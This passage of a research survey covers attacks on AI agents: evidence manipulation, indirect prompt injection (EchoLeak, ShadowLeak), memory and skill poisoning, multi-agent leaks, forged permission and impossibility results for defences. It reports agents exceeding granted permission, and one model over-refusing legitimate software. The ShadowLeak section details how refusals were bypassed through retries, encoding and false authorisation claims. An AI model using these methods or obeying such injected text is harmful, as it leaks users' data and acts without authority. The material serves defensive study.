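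The full experiment took 3,520 runs, including tests of four defences. The table gives the combined results for Qwen and DeepSeek.

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first under agenda seeding | Best product ranked first with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 100% |
| Root-query anchoring | 20.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 86.2% |
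| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

Injection detection uses a model to discard pages that contain instructions aimed at an AI. It caught every page with a planted instruction, but the agenda-seeding pages contained no instructions.

Root-query anchoring discards follow-up queries that stray too far in meaning from the user's question. It dropped only 39 percent of the queries about invented measures, because a query about a power station's stability is still close in meaning to a question about power stations. The agent also often found the attacker's evidence in the first round, before it wrote any follow-up queries. A stricter threshold would block more of the attack but also more legitimate research. Defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything also restrict legitimate research, which has to change direction as the agent learns more.

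Verification prompting tells the agent to rely only on claims that several independent sources support. It more than halved the attack's success, but partly by making the agent less likely to answer. With the prompt in place and no attack, 12.5 percent of runs ended without a top pick.

Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging to avoid this loss. The harness records which sites have mentioned each named concept. If the agent searches for a concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the harness marks the resulting pages as having a single source behind them, and the agent must not let its conclusion depend on them. This reasoning is sound because a search for an invented index will return pages about that index, and those pages are not independent evidence that it matters.

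However, the tag appeared in only 21 percent of the attacked runs. In the power station example, the first round had already returned two sites that mentioned the index, so the rule would not have applied. An attacker can also arrange this. When Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second buying guide on another domain, tagging reduced the attack's success only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent. They suggest stronger tests of independence, such as checking for links between publishers and when a term first appeared.

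The sandbox was far smaller than the web and used a basic search engine and a simple agent. Its results show that the attack can work and why some defences miss it, but not how often it would succeed against a commercial product.

### Cases outside the laboratory

For a televised consumer investigation in March 2026, investigators invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published false expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Bi and colleagues. This is the clearest public demonstration so far of web pages steering chatbots, because the investigators knew that every favourable page about the tracker was false. It doesn't show how many chatbots left the tracker out or how long the effect lasted.

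After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting content to manipulate AI answers, and changed their rules. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities. A single altered page led the system to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of reports.

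Political manipulation is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired article, *Chatbots are pushing sanctioned Russian propaganda*, as a sign that manipulation of AI search already happens. But a chatbot can repeat propaganda simply because there is a lot of it on the web. To show that a network of sites is targeting AI answers, investigators would need evidence of its operators' intentions, or of pages that few people visit but chatbots often cite.

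Bad content can also mislead a model when nobody planned to deceive it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Agents also can't count on moderators to remove false pages quickly. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for more than a decade.

Luo and colleagues note that some authors have hidden text in academic manuscripts to influence AI reviewers. This is prompt injection rather than evidence manipulation, but the incentive is similar, because the author gains if a model judges the manuscript favourably and no person looks closely at what the model read.

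### How often readers check the sources

In version A of the add-on task, a person decides what to install. This protects the company from false evidence only if that person checks the sources or already knows the evidence is false.

Most people seem to check very little. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 percent of visits to those pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent, compared with 15 percent when there was no overview.

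The study was observational, so it can't show that the overviews caused the difference, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for query type and each person's habits. They also matched clicks only to the first three sources in each overview. Many searches are also trivial, and someone choosing accounting software for a company has more reason to open a source than someone looking up an actor's age.

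People may check few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12 percent, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. People in ordinary jobs may be more careful. In a survey of staff who used an AI assistant for human resources, reported in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 48 percent said they clicked on sources sometimes or often, and 52 percent said they rarely or never did. The student sample was tiny, and the survey relied on self-reports.

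Citations can also backfire. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people became more confident in their own responses when an AI answer came with sources. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but some still relied on it too much.

Even a careful reader sees only part of the evidence. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what a system retrieved, so a page that influenced the answer may not be listed. If a site uses cloaking, the reader may open a harmless version of the page that misled the agent. Someone who opened the laboratory report on the power stations would find exactly the figures the agent had cited, and would have to ask who ran the laboratory and whether anyone else had ever used the index to discover the deception.

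### When the recommendation is a command

In version C, the assistant acts on its conclusion without waiting for a reader. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this with agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent a new ability. They asked models to recommend skills for tasks such as payroll and managing an inbox, and planted three false sources that agreed on an invented skill. Out of 18 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the invented skill in none, GPT-5.4-mini in 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16.

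In another ten cases, all involving skills for OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill every time and wrote the exact command to install it. Nothing ran the command, but an agent with command-line access could have run it in its next step.

The same GPT-5.4-mini endorsed false evidence in only 0.8 percent of the main tests. Chen and colleagues noticed that the GPT models searched very little in those tests and seemed to rely on what they had learned in training. A plausible but untested explanation for the difference is that this reliance protects a model when the question is about well-known products, but not when it is about a skill that appeared after its training.

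Claude's perfect score came with false rejections of legitimate software. Chen and colleagues repeated the questions from the ten OpenClaw cases with ordinary search results and no attack. Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or a legitimate way of adding skills to it. When they changed four of the tasks so that the skill would only read information, the false rejections stopped, but Claude still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It didn't reject the legitimate software in smaller tests of another agent system and of ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

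A low attack success rate can therefore come from good judgement, prior knowledge or refusing to help. For the office assistant, the difference matters most when the add-on is new and has few independent reviews. Prior knowledge then helps little, and an assistant that refuses every unfamiliar add-on is secure against this attack but cannot do the task.

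## How instructions hidden in content make an agent misuse its tools

Evidence manipulation can only affect a task the user has already set, such as choosing an add-on. Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker add a new task, such as copying the company's ledger to an outside server, and the agent carries it out with whatever tools it has.

### The attack step by step

In version C of the add-on task, the assistant chooses and installs the add-on alone. The attacker starts by placing an instruction where the assistant is likely to read it, such as a comparison page about accounting add-ons or an email to the employee. People rarely see the instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70 percent of the injections collected from live websites were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in a page's code.

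Next, the employee asks for an add-on, the assistant searches, and the harness adds the attacker's page to the context. Some harnesses first reduce the page to plain text, which removes the formatting that shows the instruction was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs on plain text, compared with 1.1 percent on HTML or a structured snapshot of the page.

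For the attack to work, the model must then treat the text as a command. Attackers make this more likely by disguising the instruction as part of the job. For example, they might write on the page that the ledger is needed for a compatibility check, which sounds like a sensible step before installing accounting software.

If the disguise works, the model makes an ordinary tool call to open the ledger and another to send its contents out. The harness runs both because the employee gave the assistant access to company files and the web. The file server accepts the request because it comes from a valid account with the right permissions. The attacker doesn't need a password because the assistant already has the employee's rights. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

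Finally, the ledger reaches the attacker, and nobody can get it back. The assistant can still finish the original task and report that the add-on is ready, so the employee may not notice anything wrong.

An agent can leak data without an email tool by putting the data in a web address and opening it, because the whole address goes to the server's owner. An assistant that can read company files and browse the web can therefore leak a file even in version A, where it only reports what it found.

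### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak this material. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attacker controlled only the email, but Copilot finds material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context, so the email could end up next to confidential files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could extract any data in that context without relying on the user to do anything specific.

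Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a general method of stealing data that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen other products. The injection makes the model put private data into a link to the attacker's server. The user often still has to click the link, but EchoLeak needed no click because the data leaked when Copilot displayed content that the attacker controlled, such as an image.

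*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections and got around its redaction of links. Microsoft completed a fix in May 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks and customers did not need to do anything.

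### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which users could connect to Gmail and other accounts. Radware, a security company that sells protection for agents, found that one email could make the agent leak data from the inbox.

In Radware's demonstration, the attacker again controlled only an email. The user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. Hidden instructions in the attacker's email told the agent to find the employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, then open a web address containing them. The agent did so without asking the user or showing anything on screen. Radware tested only Gmail, but warned that the same method could expose contracts, meeting notes and customer records through connections to services such as Google Drive, Outlook and Microsoft Teams.

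Radware's researchers needed several attempts, and their account shows how an attacker can practice on a public product. The agent refused a plain request to send the data out, and refused again when the email presented the request as the user's own. It treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, read its displayed reasoning, and found a tool that opened addresses directly. Naming this tool and telling the agent to retry after failures sometimes worked.

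The agent still would not put personal details into a web address, so the researchers told it to encode them first, supposedly for security. The software that ran the request then received only a string of meaningless characters. The final email, which also falsely claimed that the agent had full authorisation, succeeded in every test, although Radware does not say how many it ran.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's account has no details of the fix, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI blocked the method itself or only emails of this kind.

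Deep Research leaves decisions to a person, as in version A, but the data was sent out before anyone could read the report. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the employer's network could not have detected it.

### How an injection persists in memory

An injection on a web page normally affects only the tasks that retrieve the page. But many agents keep a memory of notes saved in one session and loaded in later ones. If the office assistant saves planted text as a note, the text can influence its work for months, even after the attacker deletes the page.

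Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for this to happen:

- The content tells the agent outright to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The content looks like a useful fact, and the agent has standing instructions to save useful facts.
- The session becomes too long and the agent summarises it. An attacker can repeat a claim many times so that it survives in the summary.
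- The agent saves a completed task as a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

For example, a page might describe a vendor as the company's approved supplier, and the assistant could save this and rely on it the next time someone needs software.

Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, planted content entered memory 50.46 percent of the time, and the retrieval rate in later sessions was 41.05 percent. Agents designed to save and look up memories more readily were easier to exploit. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poisoning affected all five memory systems it tested. Mem0 uses a model to condense each session into facts, which may remove some of the planted text, but it still stored that text 60.75 percent of the time.

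Other agents are harder to poison this way. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep much of their memory in text files. In an initial exploration, outside content rarely made either agent overwrite these files. The main experiment started with malicious text already in the files, so it didn't test this step. That text could influence both the current session and later ones, though success varied widely by model and type of attack.

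An attacker may also be able to alter the files without persuading the agent to do it. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory for every project on the computer, and the change survived a restart. Anthropic has since blocked that method. People also share configuration files widely, so users can cause the problem themselves by copying files from strangers.

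An agent can store a planted rule in its memory without later acting on it, so *MemHarmBench* (2026) measures the two separately. The 50.46 percent in Dash's study is a storage rate and does not measure how often harm followed.

### Skills that contain hostile instructions

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The add-on that the office assistant installs in version C could be a skill. The attacker would then need much less persuasion, because the assistant is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Defences that stop a model from obeying instructions found in data do little when the whole file consists of instructions.

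In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in 23 otherwise useful skills and gave the skills to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were instructions an agent should never follow, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the passwords to the attacker. The success rate of attacks using these instructions ranged from 8.5 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

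Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could try more than once. GPT-5.2 carried out the harmful instruction in 18.3 percent of single runs. When the researchers tried each instruction at five positions in the file, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9 percent of the instructions at least once, although this test used a smaller set of attacks. Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful commands were hidden in a script (62.8 percent on average) than when they were written in the skill's text (53.7 percent). In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it.

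Other instructions were harmful only in some circumstances. For example, backing up every document to an outside server is good practice if the company has approved the server, but otherwise it is theft. Agents followed instructions like these in 41 to 79 percent of cases when their own instructions did not establish whether the action was allowed. A relevant warning reduced the average rate for three of the models from 46.8 to 26.1 percent.

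Attackers have already used this method outside the laboratory. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub, a skill marketplace. The skills altered the memory files of OpenClaw agents so that the attack would persist.

### How an injection passes between agents

Some companies divide work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request, gives parts of it to specialised agents and combines their results. An injection that one agent reads can affect another that never saw the text containing it.

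*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The attacker could write to the public table but had no access to the private one.

The attack began when an employee with access to both tables asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the injection in the public table, fetched the private numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator gave this job to the email agent. The access controls worked as designed, because the system was acting for someone allowed to see the data.

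With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the numbers leaked about once in every seven to nine questions, even when the attacker did not know how the database was organised. GPT-4.1 leaked them about once in every 34 to 56 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them in this setup, but when the researchers removed the email agent, it sometimes followed an injected instruction to copy the private data into the public table, at rates between one in 78 and one in 500.

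Naik and colleagues also tested the two models together. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the agents under it, the numbers leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. Putting Claude, the more resistant model, in charge helped little because GPT-4.1-mini had already paraphrased the injection into an ordinary-looking request.

Even at one leak per 500 exposed questions, a company where 100 employees each ask one such question a day would average one leak every five days.

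### How common injections are on the live web

Many websites now contain text addressed to AI systems, but much of it is not an attack on the user. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The table groups these by purpose, and some appear in more than one row.

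| Purpose of the text | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

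Site operators added about 81 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Much of the disruptive text therefore seems meant to keep crawlers away rather than to harm anyone's assistant. The promotional text threatens the add-on task more directly, since 1,040 of the injections promoted content or products. Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the AI's standing instructions and four targeted other secrets.

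The number of hostile attempts seems to be growing from this low base. In April 2026, Google published its own study of Common Crawl. The study divided injections into harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. It found mostly individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few of the advanced methods researchers had published.

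The security company Forcepoint reached a similar conclusion in separate research. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a report in which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes obfuscated or dynamically changing injections in the company's internet traffic data but does not estimate how common they are.

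Most injections on live websites are also weak. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on commercial models such as GPT, the models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models did so in 50 of 1,200. In six cases across all the models, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The models in this test only summarised pages and had no tools, so the rates do not show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

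These studies probably undercount serious attacks. A search for known phrases misses injections in unusual wording or other languages, and a site can use cloaking to hide an injection from Common Crawl's crawler. Web archives also exclude private email, which carried the injected instructions in both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has little reason to put the instructions on a public page, where researchers could find them.

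A web archive also cannot show whether an injection caused harm, because it does not record what agents did after reading the page. The ClawHub campaign is stronger evidence of real attacks because the malicious skills changed agents' memory files, but those changes do not prove that data or money was stolen. Investigators would need logs of an agent's tool calls to connect a loss to the text that caused it. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the victim may not have those logs, so a lack of reported losses is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

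## False permission and the limit on any rule

Many of an office assistant's actions are harmful only if nobody approved them. Paying an invoice, for example, is routine if the finance director has agreed to it, but without her agreement the company loses money. An attacker can exploit this with forged permission, which is untrusted content falsely claiming that the user or another authority has approved an action. The final ShadowLeak email included a claim that the agent had full authorisation.

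Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with the day's invoices, and an email from a supplier says that the finance director approved invoice 4417 on Monday, so the payment can go out today. The email contains no hidden text or commands, and an honest supplier might write the same thing. An assistant that ignores every such claim is safe from false ones, but it also fails to pay invoices that the director really approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that attackers will rely more on false context as models get better at resisting crude commands, and that no fixed rule can stop all such attacks without blocking some genuine requests.

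### Contextual integrity

Their analysis starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether someone may share information depends on both the information and the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions.

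| Parameter | Question about the action | Answer in the invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account on the invoice |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company's |
| Information type | What action or transfer is it? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The finance director's approval |

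An attack gives at least one parameter a false value that, if true, would make the action appropriate. If the director never approved the invoice, the transmission principle is false. If the attacker also pastes in an invented message from her, the assistant may get the sender wrong too. Older attacks also supply false values, such as a fake system label on a web page, which gives a false sender.

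Even an agent with all five values right has to judge whether the action is legitimate. An email might ask it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, a quick confirmation helps the user, but an attacker could also have made it up.

### Emails that differ by one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it merely mentioned that an automated reply would be fine.

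They first ran the emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that look for prompt injection, and measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, the AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random email with a claim of authority than to a random email without one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, so they were close to guessing.

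This result partly follows from the design of the test. The emails contained none of the phrases these classifiers are trained to detect, such as "ignore all instructions". The classifiers were also given only the email, and no one can tell from an email alone what its recipient has authorised. The test therefore shows that these classifiers cannot detect forged permission, not that they fail at the job Meta built them for.

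The next test gave the emails to two models with an email tool. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of those that did not. The false claim made little difference because the model often replied even when an email made no such claim. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied more often, to 88.2 and 85.1 percent respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist only certain patterns of text, but they did not test this explanation.

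SecAlign was also worse at warning users about injections. Neither model sent an email when tested on 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier competition. But when the user asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8 percent of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6 percent.

### Rewriting a forgery until it works

Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to the original emails in only one of 150 randomly sampled scenarios (0.67 percent) where the user had not authorised sending anything. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, revising them after each attempt using a judge model's score and explanation of what had gone wrong. With three separate series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attack's success rate rose to 96.7 percent.

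In one run, a department head named Michelle asked the agent for a summary of emails about staff training. The original attack email claimed that David from Compliance had cleared her assistant to send acknowledgements. The agent refused because Michelle had given it no such instruction.

The attacker then pasted below the new message an invented earlier email in which Michelle said her assistant handled routine acknowledgements. The agent accepted the email as Michelle's and offered to reply, but sent nothing. In the next attempt, the invented email referred more vaguely to "standard HR stuff", and the agent decided that an audit record needed Michelle's personal approval. In the third attempt, the attacker mentioned training confirmations specifically and added that other department heads had already replied, and the agent sent the confirmation.

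Much of the improvement probably came from the forged quotation rather than persistence. The attacker's instructions recommended inventing a message from the user, and the attacker's first email already succeeded in 61.4 percent of cases. A real attacker could also avoid rewriting emails during the attack by refining them on another model first. The emails that worked best against Claude, unchanged, succeeded 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

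The target was more vulnerable because its standing instructions were to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. It also couldn't search Michelle's sent mail for the message she had supposedly written. The 96.7 percent rate therefore applies to an agent that has to decide from the text alone. The harm was also limited to an unauthorised email, and an agent might be more careful with a payment.

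In a second experiment, the attacker was allowed to argue that a reply was in the user's interest but not to invent permission. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0 percent of the time on GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 confirmed a speaking engagement after receiving an email that supplied the exact reply and described it as something an assistant "should just handle". However, the attacker sometimes broke the rule against inventing permission, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat the 79.0 percent figure as reliable.

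### Real permission that agents stretch too far

Agents can also act without permission when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 further scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something else. In one, a finance director told his agent to pull standard reports for Olivia. When she then asked it to approve an expense, it should have checked with the director.

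Agents were better at recognising the limits of their permission after handling ordinary requests. When the out-of-scope request came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9 percent of scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2 percent and GPT-5.4 in 36.2 percent. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7.0, 24.2 and 24.5 percent. The agents still carried out over 90 percent of the requests they were supposed to handle, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. But an attacker who can influence the early requests may be able to teach the agent that it has wider permission than the user intended.

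Explicit limits had a larger effect. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to send something outside the organisation. In one, a paralegal asked a lawyer's assistant to update a case record and tell another law firm that its contract terms were acceptable. With no stated limit on outside communication, GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had said that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

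A company can therefore prevent many of these mistakes by stating what an agent may not do. Such rules don't solve the invoice problem, because an assistant told that payments need the director's approval must still decide whether she gave it.

### The theorem

Let w⁺ be a situation in which an action a is appropriate, such as paying an invoice that the director approved. Let w⁻ be a situation in which a is inappropriate but an attacker has made it look the same to the agent as w⁺. O(w) is everything the agent can observe in situation w, including its memory and the results of any checks. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it takes action a given what it observes.

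If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the agent has no basis for treating the two situations differently and must act with the same probability, p, in both. Therefore

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = p + (1 − p) = 1.

The first term is the chance of executing the forgery, and the second is the chance of blocking the genuine request. They always sum to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more. An agent that always makes the same choice on the same evidence is always wrong in one of the two situations.

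For example, suppose 1,000 payment requests look identical to the assistant, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are forged. If p is 0.9, the assistant executes 9 forgeries and blocks 99 genuine requests on average. Raising p to 0.99 reduces the blocked genuine requests to about 10, but the assistant then executes nearly all the forgeries. Lowering p to 0.5 stops half the forgeries but blocks 495 genuine requests.

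The best choice depends on the cost of each mistake. If a forged payment costs L and a blocked genuine payment costs c, the expected cost is

10pL + 990(1 − p)c.

This cost is linear in p, so it is always cheapest to pay either every request or none. Paying every request is cheaper when L is less than 99 times c. If each blocked payment costs the company $20 in staff time and late fees, it should pay every request only if a forgery costs less than $1,980. But attackers who learn that the assistant always pays will send more forgeries. With 100 forgeries instead of 10, the threshold falls to $198.

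### What the theorem leaves open

The mathematics is simple, and the theorem's significance depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that these pairs exist in every deployment, so the theorem is weaker than their title may suggest. It also takes the relevant norm as given, so it doesn't determine which actions are appropriate.

Their experiments don't establish that such pairs are common either. Michelle's request for a summary gave the agent no permission to send anything, whatever the quoted email said, and a search of her sent mail might have exposed the forgery. The agent failed because it judged the evidence badly and had no tool for that search. Developers can improve its judgment and add the tool.

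Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy. They argue that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for a general assistant that acts on emails about contracts, travel and hiring, but less so for an agent that only pays invoices, because the company knows in advance which claim that agent has to check.

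### Signed approvals and calls to the user

A trusted check, such as a digital signature, can remove the ambiguity by giving the agent different evidence in the two situations. The finance director approves an invoice in a program that signs it with a secret key, and the payment software checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who writes a convincing email still cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

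If the director signs all 990 genuine approvals, the assistant can pay every one and reject all 10 forgeries. If she signs only 940, the other 50 still look the same as the forgeries. The theorem then applies to 60 requests instead of 1,000. Rejecting all 60 would stop every forgery but also block 50 genuine payments, compared with 990 without signatures.

The company has to issue keys, replace lost ones and persuade busy managers to use the system. The signature also has to cover the amount and the bank account, or an attacker could attach a real approval to a different payment. Each approval needs a unique number so that nobody can use it twice. A signature shows only that the director's key approved the invoice, so it doesn't help if someone stole the key or deceived her into signing.

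The assistant could instead ask the director about each payment, using contact details from the company's own records rather than from the email. At two minutes per request, 1,000 requests would take her about 33 hours. If the assistant asked only about the 60 unsigned requests, it would take her two hours. These figures are illustrative because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not measure how long verification takes.

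People also make mistakes. If the director confirms a genuine request with probability t and a forged one with probability f, the two error rates sum to

f + (1 − t) = 1 − (t − f).

The theorem describes the case where t = f, in which the check does not separate genuine requests from forged ones. Suppose she confirms 98 percent of genuine requests and 5 percent of forgeries. If she reviews all 1,000 requests, the company will block about 20 genuine payments and make an average of one forged payment in every two such batches.

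She also needs to see the payment the software will actually make. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, cites earlier work on people approving a summary that differed from what the agent then ran. Injected text can also lead an agent to approve access not mentioned in its task. The study evaluates a check that runs on the server receiving the approval and needs no change to the agent's prompt or model.

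Asking the director turns version C, where the assistant acts alone, into version B for that payment. Signatures preserve more autonomy because she can approve an invoice before the assistant sees it. A company can also make a forgery less valuable by limiting the payments the assistant can make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends asking both whether a filter can block untrusted content and what authority that content can trigger.

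### Other impossibility results

Other researchers have proved limits on training and filtering, but each result covers only part of an agent. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model alone. They treat its output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. Text more typical of the bad component increases its weight. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After 20 sentences, the two components have about equal weight, and after 30 the bad one has about a thousand times the weight of the good one. Training that makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible therefore leaves some prompt that can produce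 it.

The proof assumes that the model divides into components in this way and that further text keeps distinguishing them. It also lets the attacker use a prompt as long as the attack requires. Wolf and colleagues found some support for these assumptions in experiments on Llama models. But the proof does not cover a harness that limits input length or withholds the payment tool.

Filters outside the model have a different limit. A filter that runs much faster than the model can miss harmful instructions that the model is able to follow. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have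 time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

This proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also uses a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Checking whether a bank account is on an approved list is much easier, so the result does not rule out that kind of control on an agent.

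Encoding causes a related problem for output filters. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output and that the recipient may know how to undo it. A filter then cannot tell a harmless string from an encoded harmful one, so it has to allow everything or nothing. The ShadowLeak attack used a simple version of this by having the agent encode personal details before sending them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring rather than concluding that such systems are indefensible.

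Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof gives each prompt a danger score, and a prompt counts as safe only if its score is below a threshold. A series of safe prompts can approach a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the prompt they approach unchanged. That prompt does not count as safe, so the wrapper has not made every prompt safe.

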